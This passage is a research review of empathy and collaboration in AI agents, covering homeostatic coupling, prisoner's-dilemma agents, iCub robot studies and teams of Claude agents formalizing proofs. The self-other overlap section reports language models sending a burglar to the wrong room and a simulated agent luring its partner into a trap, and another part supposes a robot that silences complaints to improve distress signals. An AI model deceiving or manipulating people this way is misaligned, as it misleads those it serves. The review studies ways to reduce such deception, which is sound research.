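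The arithmetic explains the result. In this environment D is about 3.00 when energy is low and 0.05 when it is high, a difference of roughly 2.94. A possessor with high energy that gives up a meal runs a 10% risk of going low, which raises its expected D by 0.29. Feeding a hungry partner is worth half of 2.94, or 1.47, to a coupled possessor and nothing to an uncoupled one, however well it can see. For a possessor that looks one step ahead, any w above 0.1 would be enough to make sharing worthwhile.

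The other two environments let agents move. In the second, the possessor can fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the third, both agents roam a field, and either can have an accident that leaves it unable to move. It then starves in about 300 steps unless its partner brings food. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobile partner, but uncoupled agents did not, even though any of them might later need rescuing.

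These results count against the simplest version of the idea, that bodily needs alone lead to care for others. All the agents had needs, but only those with an added coupling term helped. Yoshida and Man conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis.

The finding that observation is not enough also depends on the reward Yoshida and Man chose. A possessor that keeps its own energy high earns nothing further by surviving, so it loses nothing when its partner starves and the episode ends. If they had given a small reward for every step survived, a possessor that could see its partner's energy would have had a selfish reason to feed it. People often help each other because they depend on each other, and a study of empathy needs to separate that motive from empathy.

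### Reading hunger from outward signs

The coupled agents had an unrealistic advantage, since the simulator told them exactly how their partner was doing. In the 2025 study, Yoshida and Man replaced this information with an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computes from an agent's energy. The network's weights are random, so the numbers have no obvious meaning. The possessor learns to interpret them as follows:

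1. It records its own expression alongside its own energy, and trains a decoder to work out the energy from the expression.
2. It applies this decoder to its partner's expression, which gives an estimate of the partner's energy.
3. It calculates the partner's drive from the estimate and adds half of it to its own drive.

The decoder never needs the partner's true energy. On the row of squares, coupled pairs with a trained decoder lasted 2,147 steps on average, and between 2,625 and 2,812 if the possessor also used the partner's expression or estimated energy when choosing its actions. Pairs without coupling lasted about 350 steps. A partner that started at the set value and never ate would last 333, so the uncoupled possessors had evidently learned to feed only themselves.

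Coupled pairs also survived fairly well with an untrained decoder, lasting between 1,125 and 1,628 steps. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and call for more experiments. The margins of error are wide, and training the decoder made a clear difference only for possessors with both kinds of empathy.

The method works because both agents have the same expression network, as members of one species might. If a partner showed its condition half as strongly as the possessor would, the possessor would read a true state of −0.8 as −0.4. It would then calculate a drive of 0.16 instead of 0.64, and the partner would get a quarter of the concern it should. A robot that learned what distress looks like from its own battery and motors would have much more trouble reading a human being. Engineers could train it on people's faces and voices instead, but it would then be learning about people from data,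 as ordinary AI systems do, and its own body would contribute little.

### How much weight is enough?

Feeding a partner costs a well-fed agent little. The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test, because betrayal always pays better there. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game looks like this, with the agent's payoff first in each pair:

| | Other cooperates | Other betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
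| Agent betrays | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the agent adds w times the other's payoff to its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and betraying is worth 5, so the agent cooperates when w is above 2/3. If the other betrays, cooperating is worth 5w and betraying is worth 1 + w, so the agent cooperates when w is above 1/4. The agent therefore cooperates whatever the other does when w is above 2/3.

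Between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent cooperates with a player who betrays it, because it gives up 1 point and the other player gains 4. It betrays a player who cooperates, because it gains 2 points and the other player loses only 3. The more such an agent trusts its partner to cooperate, the less reason it has to cooperate itself, which is the opposite of the effect trust had in the stag hunt.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied agents that play this game repeatedly. Each agent minimises

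G = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(other)

where each G is an expected free energy, which in this game comes down to an expected payoff with its sign reversed. The weight λ runs from 0, for an agent that considers only itself, to 1, for one that considers only its partner. It is another way of writing w, since w = λ/(1 − λ), and the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 become 0.2 and 0.4.

Some agents predicted their partner with a fixed rule based on the history of play. Others also learned about the partner as they went, estimating how cooperative, reciprocating, predictable and empathic it was. The table gives the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, when both had the same λ:

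| λ | Equivalent w | Fixed prediction | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Cooperation rises steeply but doesn't jump at λ = 0.4, because the agents choose with some randomness. Two agents that are nearly indifferent each cooperate about half the time, so both cooperate in about a quarter of rounds. For agents without learning, Albarracin and colleagues calculate that the rise is steepest at λ = 0.451, where each agent cooperates two-thirds of the time. Reliable cooperation, meaning in more than 80% of rounds, required a λ of about 0.5, at which an agent counts its partner's payoff as much as its own.

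### What prediction adds

Albarracin and colleagues also gave the learning ability to agents with λ at 0, to separate understanding from caring. Pairs of these agents almost never cooperated, and neither did selfish agents without the ability. Pairs with the ability and λ at 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. Learning helped agents near the threshold. When the agent's λ was 0.4 and its partner's was fixed at 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%. Albarracin and colleagues call the effect modest, although the table above shows larger gains when both agents were near the threshold.

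Prediction alone adds nothing at λ = 0, which follows almost directly from the game. These agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round betrayal scores higher whatever the other agent does, so even a perfect forecast can't change a selfish agent's best move. The result therefore does not show that cooperation in general requires empathy, since foresight can be enough in a stag hunt.

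An agent that looks further ahead can also have a selfish reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Against this strategy, an agent with λ at 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one round ahead and in 95% when it looked two rounds ahead. The payoffs suggest that a purely selfish agent would do much the same. If it expects a tit-for-tat player to cooperate now, it can earn 3 + 5 = 8 over two rounds by cooperating and then betraying, but only 5 + 1 = 6 by betraying twice, so it cooperates. The same calculation applies in the next round, so the agent keeps postponing the betrayal.

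Empathy is most useful where selfish foresight fails, with partners who can't retaliate or whom the agent will never meet again. It also exposes the agent to exploitation. When paired with a selfish agent, an agent with λ at 0.6 cooperated almost constantly and earned about 5 points less per round than its partner. In a separate test against a player that always betrays, it forecast the betrayals almost perfectly and still cooperated. Cooperating was the better choice under its own objective, because with w at 1.5, letting the other player take 5 points is worth 7.5, while betraying it in return is worth only 2.5.

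The obvious remedy is to let λ fall when a partner exploits the agent, which Albarracin and colleagues propose but did not test. If λ dropped to zero after a betrayal, the agent would behave much like the player in Skyrms's repeated game who cooperates until the other side betrays, so its cooperation would depend partly on reciprocity. It could also mistake an injured partner's failure to help for exploitation and withdraw. The group is working on a version in which the agent's own resources regulate λ. This would give the agent's bodily state a role again, but the agent might care least about its partner when food is short, which is when the partner is likely to need help most.

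### Is this more than a changed reward?

Coupling two drives has the same effect as adding two rewards. Reward is the drop in D, and the coupled D is a sum, so the agent earns its own homeostatic reward plus w times its partner's. Engineers have long trained teams on fully shared rewards, as in Overcooked. The rewards of Yoshida and Man's agents fall between fully shared and purely selfish.

The body supplies a measure of need. With the squared drive, a meal reduces D by 0.15 for an agent at −0.8, by 0.09 at −0.5 and by 0.05 at −0.3. With w at 0.5, feeding a partner at −0.8 is worth 0.075 to the possessor, which therefore shares its meal if it is at −0.3 but eats it if it is at −0.5. This is a sensible rule, and nobody has to specify separately who should eat when. But an engineer could get the same rule without mentioning homeostasis, by making each extra unit of food worth less than the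 one before, as economists routinely do. Yoshida and Man did not compare their agents with ones trained on such a reward, so the benefit of the biological framing is unknown.

Albarracin and colleagues expect the same split between prediction and concern in any design that models a partner separately from how much it weights the partner's outcomes, whether or not it uses active inference. They think active inference contributes a common scale on which an agent can weigh its own preferences against its partner's welfare and the value of learning more about the partner.

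Human empathy may itself be a changed reward, produced by evolution, and a changed reward can be what a machine partner needs. But a programmer can make that change in one line of ordinary code, which weakens the argument for copying the brain. The argument would be stronger if some form of empathy worked by means other than reward.

### Training a model to treat others as itself

Self-other overlap is a possible basis for empathy in AI agents. When people see someone in pain, their brains respond partly as they would to their own pain. This overlap is greater in people who have performed extreme acts of altruism and smaller in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried to produce a similar overlap in language models to reduce deception. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that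 language models did well on standard psychological tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy, though it is hard to know what a model's answers about its own feelings mean.

The method uses pairs of sentences that differ only in who they are about. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers run the model on both and measure the average squared difference in its internal activity at one layer. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce this difference, without ever telling the model which answer is right.

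In the test, a cheap object is in one room and an expensive one in another, and only the model knows which is where. The model and Bob both want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks where it is. Carauleanu and colleagues count an answer as deceptive if it sends Bob to the cheap object. They tested five fine-tuned copies of each model on 250 versions of the scenario:

| Model | Deceptive before | When asked to be honest | After fine-tuning |
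|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general test of ability stayed about the same for Mistral and fell by roughly 5% for the other two. The effect also held in most variations of the scenario. In a treasure hunt with quite different wording, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but hardly changed in Mistral, at 99.7%. Mistral's starting rate of deception is uncertain. The abstract for *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS site gives a fall in deception from 95.2% to 15.9%, which suggests that the starting rate depends on details of the set-up.

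The drop in deceptive answers is large, but it is less clear that overlap caused it. In Gemma, the researchers' main measure of overlap across the network didn't change, and they found an increase only when they measured a different set of layers. They also compared the method only with asking the model to be honest. A better baseline would have been equally heavy fine-tuning on pairs of sentences unrelated to self and other. No independent group seems to have published such a test, and all three models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

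Carauleanu and colleagues also applied the method to a pair of simulated agents. The blue agent has information about which of two landmarks is the goal, while the red agent lacks it and follows blue. Blue had learned to lure red to the false landmark and trap it there. After fine-tuning for self-other overlap, blue behaved much like an agent trained without an incentive to deceive. But "self" here meant blue's internal activity when red was out of range, and "other" meant its activity when red was nearby, so making the two alike teaches blue to act as if red weren't there. An agent that ignores its partner can't lure it into a trap, but it also can't wait for its partner, which Jiang and colleagues' agents had to do.

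Critics make a related point about language models, that a useful assistant has to distinguish itself from its user. Someone who asks a robot to make them lunch doesn't want the robot to treat the lunch as its own. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this with a scenario in which Bob and the model had seen the same object in different places. When asked where Bob thought it was, the fine-tuned models were right 95% to 100% of the time. This only partly answers the critics, because it shows that the models could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own, but not that they could distinguish his interests from theirs.

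Later training might also undo the overlap. An agent that represents its partner's meal as its own will expect a reward that never arrives, and ordinary learning corrects such errors. Human empathy persists despite a lifetime of these corrections, so the brain may have some way of protecting it. The blue agent kept behaving honestly while its reward still favoured deception, but the overlap term was active throughout that training, so this doesn't show whether the overlap would last without it.

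Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call self-other overlap "primarily intuition-driven" and object that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other inside a model. In their alternative, an agent that has learned one game uses its own way of acting as a first guess about how other agents act. In a small grid world, a system that had learned to collect food watched one agent head for an edge of the grid while a decoy moved at random. It learned to imitate the agent with the goal. Kuhn and colleagues did not compare it with a system that started without the first guess, so it is unclear how much the guess helped. So far the system only infers what others are trying to do. Kuhn and colleagues leave combining those aims with the system's own for future work, and the results of Albarracin and colleagues suggest that the weight given to each will matter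 a great deal.

### Whose needs, and how much

In both the homeostatic and the active-inference studies, the researchers set the weight on the partner's welfare by hand. This is a fair criticism of any claim that care "emerges" from having a body, but a weaker objection to the engineering, since designers choose every other reward too. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that their weight, λ, could instead develop through experience or selection over generations. Selection poses a difficulty, though, because under their own payoffs a generous agent among selfish ones earns nothing while the selfish ones prosper. Generosity would need some protection to spread, such as letting agents choose their partners, which helped the stag hunters in Skyrms and Pemantle's simulations.

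Empathy can also go wrong without any intent to harm. The coupled possessors that couldn't observe their partner's energy fed the partner far more often than necessary. And an agent that judges its partner by outward signs earns its reward when those signs improve, even if the partner's condition doesn't. Yoshida and Man's possessor could change its partner's expression only by feeding the partner. A household robot could change the signs in other ways, such as distracting a person in pain or discouraging complaints.

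A homeostatic agent responds to bodily needs, so it would press food on someone who is fasting for religious reasons. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) propose that agents infer other people's preferences and act to fulfil them, while taking care not to make anyone worse off. Such an agent would respect the fast, but the proposal is only a mathematical sketch. An agent that serves preferences will also serve bad ones. In the burglar test, for example, Carauleanu and colleagues count it as a success when the model tells Bob where the valuables are, but the householder might prefer a model that lied.

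The householder isn't part of the test, and none of the other experiments includes a third party whose losses count. An agent with w set to 0.5 for its partner and zero for everyone else gains by taking a stranger's last meal and giving it to its partner. Adding the stranger to the sum would fix this case, but someone would first have to decide how much weight to give strangers. An agent with needs of its own also has a reason to protect itself, and its designers have to decide how much its self-protection should count against the needs of the people around it.

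## Experiments in which people work with brain-inspired machines

Paul Verschure's group and its partner laboratories have given an existing humanoid robot drives that include learning the names of things and talking about what it knows, so it needs a person nearby. Its control system follows Distributed Adaptive Control (DAC), which is both a theory of the mind and brain and a design for robots. The group also tested the robot with members of the public, which the spiking, active-inference and homeostatic studies did not do.

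### Four layers and three columns

DAC stacks four layers of control. Three columns run through them, one for the state of the world, one for the state of the agent itself and one for action. Moulin-Frier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *DAC-h3*, describe a version for the iCub, a child-sized, open-source research robot with 53 joints. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Layer | World | Self | Action |
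|---|---|---|---|
| Somatic | Cameras and microphone | Needs | Motors |
| Reactive | Detects people and objects | Monitors the drives | Runs ready-made behaviours, such as pointing |
| Adaptive | Recognises faces, objects and words | Links them to what the robot already knows | Selects the next action |
| Contextual | Remembers episodes | Holds goals | Makes plans |

The somatic layer is the body. The reactive layer keeps the robot's needs within bounds. Yoshida and Man's agents regulated their energy similarly, but the iCub's needs concern knowledge. Each drive starts at 0.5 and triggers a behaviour when it falls below 0.25. In one setting, the drive to acquire knowledge falls by 0.01 per second for every object whose name the robot doesn't know. The robot therefore asks its first question after about 8 seconds when there are three unnamed objects on the table, but waits 25 seconds when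 only one is left. The drive to express knowledge falls by 0.004 per second for each named object, so a robot that knows all three waits about 21 seconds before pointing at one and naming it. If both drives need attention at once, a controller gives priority to acquiring knowledge, which Moulin-Frier and colleagues say gives the robot a curious personality.

The adaptive layer learns from these exchanges, for example by linking a person's face to the name they give. The contextual layer uses what the robot has learned to pursue goals over longer periods, and can suspend the drives while doing so.

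The robot's overall layout is more brain-inspired than its parts. One memory module takes its idea from the hippocampus, but Microsoft software recognises speech, a convolutional network recognises objects, and programmers wrote the action plans by hand. Moulin-Frier and colleagues acknowledge this mixture and call the planning "quite rigid". If the robot works well with people, the reason could be the layered layout or good engineering within the layers. To find out which, someone would have to connect the same parts in an ordinary layout and compare the results.

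### Six questions about a cube

According to DAC, an animal working out how to act needs to know why, what, where and when, and also who if there are other agents. Vouloutsi, Blancas Munoz and colleagues, in *A new biomimetic approach towards educational robotics*, call this the H5W problem, after the initials of the six questions. The iCub stores events in a matching format, as simple sentences with a subject, a verb and, where they apply, an object, a place and a time.

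Suppose a person and the iCub face each other across a table. Only the robot can reach one end of it and only the person can reach the other, but both can reach the middle. The person wants the robot to take a cube that is lying at the person's end. The task passes through the layers as follows:

1. The cameras pick up the scene, and the reactive layer detects a person and several objects without names. The drive to acquire knowledge falls until the robot points at the cube and asks what it is.
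2. The person answers, "This is the cube." The adaptive layer extracts the word "cube" and links it to the object's appearance.
3. The person says, "Take the cube." The contextual layer turns this into a goal, which is to have the cube at the robot's end. Since the cube is now at the person's end, the plan has two actions. The robot will ask the person to push the cube to the middle, and then pull it the rest of the way.
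4. The drives freeze. The adaptive layer looks up where the cube is and starts the behaviours for asking and pulling. The robot tries each action up to three times, until its cameras show the cube in the right area.
5. The drives start to fall again, and the robot may raise its hand, wiggle a finger and ask what that part of its body is called.

The robot can then record who pushed the cube, where and when. It also stores its own goals and drive levels, which lets it answer "Why did you do that?" and might be useful to someone overseeing it. It stores the person's words and actions but not their motives. In one story it generated about a toy, the robot explained the person's behaviour by its own goal: "You gave the toy to me because I wanted it". That explanation is plausible, but the robot could not represent a person who handed over the toy out of boredom.

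The iCub models its partner by analogy with itself, an approach called "other like self". It watches how the parts of its own arm move together, watches the person, and pairs up the joints that correspond. Once it has learned the name for its own arm, it can point to the person's arm and name it. Another module redraws the scene from the person's position, so that software trained on the robot's view also works for the person's view. Like the self-based predictor in MAToM, this works only as far as the partner resembles the robot. It also covers only bodies and viewpoints and leaves out most of what a partner might intend, so the plan for taking the cube would be the same whether the partner was helpful or reluctant.

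### Six people and an octopus

Moulin-Frier and colleagues tested a simplified version of the system with six people who had not used it before. A toy octopus, a blue cube and a duck lay on the table, and each participant had to rearrange them by talking to the robot. Participants could say "Give me the octopus" or "Please take the octopus", and could name an object when the robot asked. They could move objects themselves only when the robot asked them to.

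The experiment compared three levels of initiative. In the medium condition, the drives fell at the rates given above. Dividing these rates by 2.5 in the slow condition delayed the first question to about 21 seconds, and multiplying them by 2.5 in the fast condition brought it forward to about 3 seconds. Two people took part in each condition.

With the slow robot, one participant finished very quickly and the other took a long time. The fast robot learned the names sooner, but it talked and pointed so much that participants struggled to give it an order, and one of them also took a long time. Moulin-Frier and colleagues saw a better balance in the medium condition. This is plausible, but if the robot's initiative made no difference, the medium condition would still come out best in a third of such trials. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their personality and impressions,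 but the researchers did not analyse the answers because their paper was mainly about the architecture. They add that solid statistics would require many more participants. They present the trial as a demonstration, and it does show that strangers could use the robot and that changing the rates altered who took the lead.

The trial gives little information about the architecture, because all three versions of the robot shared it. In this task, the drive to acquire knowledge amounts to a timer that runs faster when more objects lack a name. The researchers also switched off the matching of body parts, so the trial did not test that part of the "other like self" model. Only the participants knew the target arrangement. The robot carried out one order at a time and shared no goal with them beyond the next move, so even the looser definition of collaboration hardly applies.

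*iCub-HRI* (Fischer, Puigbò and colleagues, 2018) describes the software's release as an open library from which users can choose the modules they need. The paper also describes a tutorial but reports no new trial with participants. The library makes it much easier for other researchers to run the missing comparison, by replacing the drives with a plain timer and seeing whether participants notice.

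### A robot tutor and a talking table

Larger experiments had come earlier. In *Towards the synthetic self*, Lallee, Vouloutsi and colleagues (2015) started from the concern that even a minor inconsistency in a robot's behaviour can greatly affect how people see and react to it. *Learning from a robot* (Vouloutsi, 2017), a doctoral thesis from Verschure's laboratory, describes the experiments at length.

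In one of them, 74 adults played a matching game on a table with a built-in display. They took turns with a partner to pair capitals with countries, most of them outside Europe, and the table flashed green for a correct pair and red for a wrong one. Some adults played with the iCub, which had one of three styles of behaviour. Others played with the table alone, which spoke the robot's lines through a loudspeaker, or with another person. Each participant took a test before and after the game. Vouloutsi also measured how long they spent looking at their partner:

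| Partner | Adults | Average time looking at the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Table with a loudspeaker | 13 | 2.7 seconds |
| Robot staring at the middle of the table | 15 | 16.4 seconds |
| Robot looking at the pieces | 15 | 7.8 seconds |
| Robot that also looked at the player and changed its expression | 15 | 19.9 seconds |
| Another person | 16 | 3.7 seconds |

The talking table is a better baseline than most studies in this field have, because it removes the robot's body but keeps the task and the words. Adults learned in every condition, and the amount did not differ significantly, so the robot's body and social behaviour attracted attention without detectably improving learning. People playing with each other hardly looked up from the game, so a lot of eye contact isn't necessarily a sign of a good partnership.

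With about 15 people in each group, however, the experiment would often have missed any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, which is a large effect in education. It can therefore rule out a very large advantage from the robot, but not a smaller one. Vouloutsi suggests that the table's flashes may have been enough to teach people the answers. Vouloutsi and colleagues write in the conference paper that the robot explained why a pair was wrong, but the thesis mentions only general encouragement after an answer. If the thesis is right, the robot taught players no geography beyond what the table had already shown them.

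A version for 34 children was about sorting waste into recycling bins. Their scores rose slightly, but not significantly in any condition. The children looked at the most expressive robot for 31 seconds on average, about twice as long as they looked at the robot with the fixed stare.

Neither version tested most of the theory. Vouloutsi and colleagues say that their pilot assessed only the reactive layer, whose responses the programmers had fixed in advance. In DAC's account of learning, a tutor should keep each student confused enough to make progress but not so confused that they give up. The adaptive layer was supposed to adjust the lesson accordingly. A fair test of DAC as a theory of teaching would have to include that layer and compare it with an ordinary program that makes the questions harder after correct answers.

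### How social a robot seems

The matching game measured whether people learned something, but other experiments by the group measured only how people saw the robot or reacted to it. In one, Vouloutsi asked 82 students to spend time with the iCub in one of six conditions. In the simplest, the robot did nothing. In the most elaborate, it tracked faces, kept a suitable distance, talked, reacted to touch, showed emotions and played games. People judged the robot more lifelike, likeable and intelligent the more it did, but adding games to a robot that already talked and reacted to touch made no significant difference.

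The group also showed the most elaborate version at a public event, where some visitors played with the robot and others just watched. Both gave it similar ratings. Vouloutsi welcomes this result because it means that researchers can collect opinions from onlookers. But it also weakens the ratings as evidence of collaboration. If onlookers rate the robot much as its partners do, the ratings probably reflect little of what it is like to work with. A robot with no architecture at all might also get high ratings if a skilled person controlled it.

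Another experiment adapted Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience studies. The iCub had to match colours to their names, and 31 adults had to give it simulated electric shocks when it made a mistake, which it did in 18 of 24 rounds. Twelve participants said they wanted to stop, and two did. Those twelve held the shock button down for 0.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 seconds for the others. One man said he disliked mistreating "animated beings, even if they are not alive".

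Yoshida and Man tried to make an agent respond to its partner's distress, whereas this experiment tested whether people respond to a robot's. Many evidently did, but the robot's behaviour again explained little. The length of the shocks did not differ significantly between participants whose robot made eye contact, changed its expression, did both or did neither. Vouloutsi concludes that the participants' personalities and beliefs about robots may have mattered more. So the study gives no reason to think that the drives and emotions inside the robot were needed to produce the sympathy, which a recorded cry of pain might also have produced.

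Sympathy can also interfere with a task. A person who feels sorry for a robot may avoid correcting it or be slow to switch it off. A robot that seems more social therefore isn't automatically a better partner, so researchers need to measure the quality of the joint work separately.

### What happened when people joined the kitchen

Research on the soup-making game Overcooked has focused on the joint score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested agents that had trained only with copies of themselves. The agents made soup very efficiently with their copies but did much worse with people, because they had learned to rely on a partner who moved exactly as they would. Agents that had trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, did better with real people.

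That result is now mainly of historical interest, because engineers soon found that they could train agents without the recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent with a varied group of simulated partners, including half-trained versions that still played badly. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained with copies of themselves or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

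Both improvements came from changing who the agent practised with, not from copying the brain. This fits Mon-Williams and colleagues' finding in simulation about the value of varied partners. An agent trained this way is therefore the obvious baseline for a brain-inspired cook. Li and colleagues' spiking agent, which did so well with unfamiliar simulated partners, has not yet been compared with this baseline or tested with people.

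Overcooked is a narrow test because players can't talk, the recipe is fixed and both players gain from every soup. A DAC robot can ask for the name of an object it doesn't recognise, but the game never requires that ability. However, the game's score doesn't depend on how much people like their partner, and the same agent can play with dozens of strangers under identical conditions. Those conditions are much harder to arrange with a robot that sometimes fails to grasp an object.

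### Better than either alone?

A person and an AI system can work together smoothly and still do worse than the system would alone. Suppose that, working alone, a doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and an AI system reads 85 correctly. The doctor then sees the system's answers and overrules 12 of them, five rightly and seven wrongly. Together they read 83 scans correctly, three more than the doctor alone but two fewer than the system alone.

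This pattern is common. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though the result depended on the type of task. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews 60 years of research on working with computers. It describes a "performance paradox", in which teams tend to do worse than AI alone at judgments and decisions but gain from working together when they create content or formulate problems. Tong attributes the failures partly to people trusting the system too much or too little, and partly to the gradual loss of their own skills.

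In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person received advice from a program. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a lot since then, which makes "AI alone" harder to beat. The finding also doesn't carry over directly to physical tasks such as the iCub experiment, where the robot couldn't reach the octopus by itself and the participants couldn't reach the robot's end of the table. When neither partner can do the job alone, the useful comparison is with a different kind of partner.

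One candidate comes from an old disagreement that Tong describes. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider imagined computers as colleagues, and two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart presented them as tools for extending what a person can do. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now sides with Engelbart and argues that designers should build "supertools" instead of teammates. Supertools do a lot automatically but leave the person firmly in control. The fast version of the iCub illustrates the worry about control, because its initiative left people little room to give orders.

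A supertool for the octopus task would be easy to build. The person would tap an object on a screen and then tap its destination, and a robot arm would move it. A light would show when the object had to be pushed closer. The arm would have no drives or memory of past meetings, and it would not ask questions about its fingers. If people finished faster or made fewer mistakes with the iCub than with this arm, that would be evidence for the robot as a partner. To attribute the advantage to the brain-inspired architecture, the researchers would also need a third group working with an equally talkative iCub that ran ordinary control software.

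## Teams of language-model agents as a comparison

For work done on a computer, a brain-inspired partner has to outperform language-model agents, which already exist. A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run programs and edit files, and companies now run these agents in teams. Their transformer design borrows at most loosely from the brain. The agents in the teams described below have no bodily drives and no purpose-built component for modelling partners. Whatever they achieve together is therefore possible without copying the brain more closely than they do.

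### A proof in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents rewrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, dozens of agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including proofs of about 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions about what to do first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

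The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built. The work then went like this:

1. An agent splits a hard statement into smaller statements that together imply it. The platform records in a graph which statements depend on which.
2. Other agents usually check that each new statement is true as written.
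3. An agent looking for work asks the graph which unproved statements are ready, and picks one.
4. It writes a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. Each statement and each proof has its own file, so agents don't overwrite each other's work.
5. When all the pieces under a statement have proofs, the platform marks that statement as proved, and so on up to the final theorem.

The graph served as the team's shared memory, so no single agent had to remember everything. *Prove2Me* (2026), a page about the platform from Columbia's DAPLab, reports that agents in the earlier attempts had also duplicated each other's work.

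The second step is needed because Lean checks proofs, and an agent can waste days trying to prove something false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Before anyone had started on a proof, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The platform had checked the statements one at a time, so Anthropic later rechecked the whole proof independently. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he also compiled the code and confirmed it.

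The special platform turned out not to be essential. In a later experiment, reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. One agent led and 999 helped, using an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. However, the researchers gave this team a head start by supplying 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

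Axiom Math, an AI company, used agents to formalize a longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* as a map of 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. The project had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the project found an alternative route.

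### Why proofs suit a team

Suppose a proof has 1,000 pieces and each agent gets its piece right 90% of the time. If nobody checks the pieces, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, which is practically zero. Even agents that are right 99.9% of the time would produce a correct proof just 37% of the time. If a computer rejects every bad piece, the agents that are right 90% of the time can try again, and they need about 1,111 attempts in total, on average, to finish the proof.

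An agent in such a team has little need to trust its partners or predict what they will do. In the stag hunt for ten, one absent hunter makes the hunt fail for the other nine, but in a proof project another agent can pick up an abandoned piece, and a proved lemma remains valid no matter which agent proved it. These projects are good evidence that ordinary agents can divide up enormous jobs, but they hardly test the abilities that a model of a partner is meant to provide.

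The agents also had a known proof to follow. Buzzard writes that the Fermat proof "faithfully follows the early literature" and adds no new mathematics. Still, the agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, corrected one another's statements and changed plans when an approach failed. That meets the looser definition of collaboration, even though people set the final goal.

### When nobody checks the whole

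Most jobs have no equivalent of Lean, and many have goals that conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

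The budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 28 patients with sepsis, and catching 27 of the 28 would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not catch that many and stay within the budget, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. A manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

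More capable models don't always have larger gaps, though. In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will behave in one kind of team from how it behaves alone or in a different kind of team.

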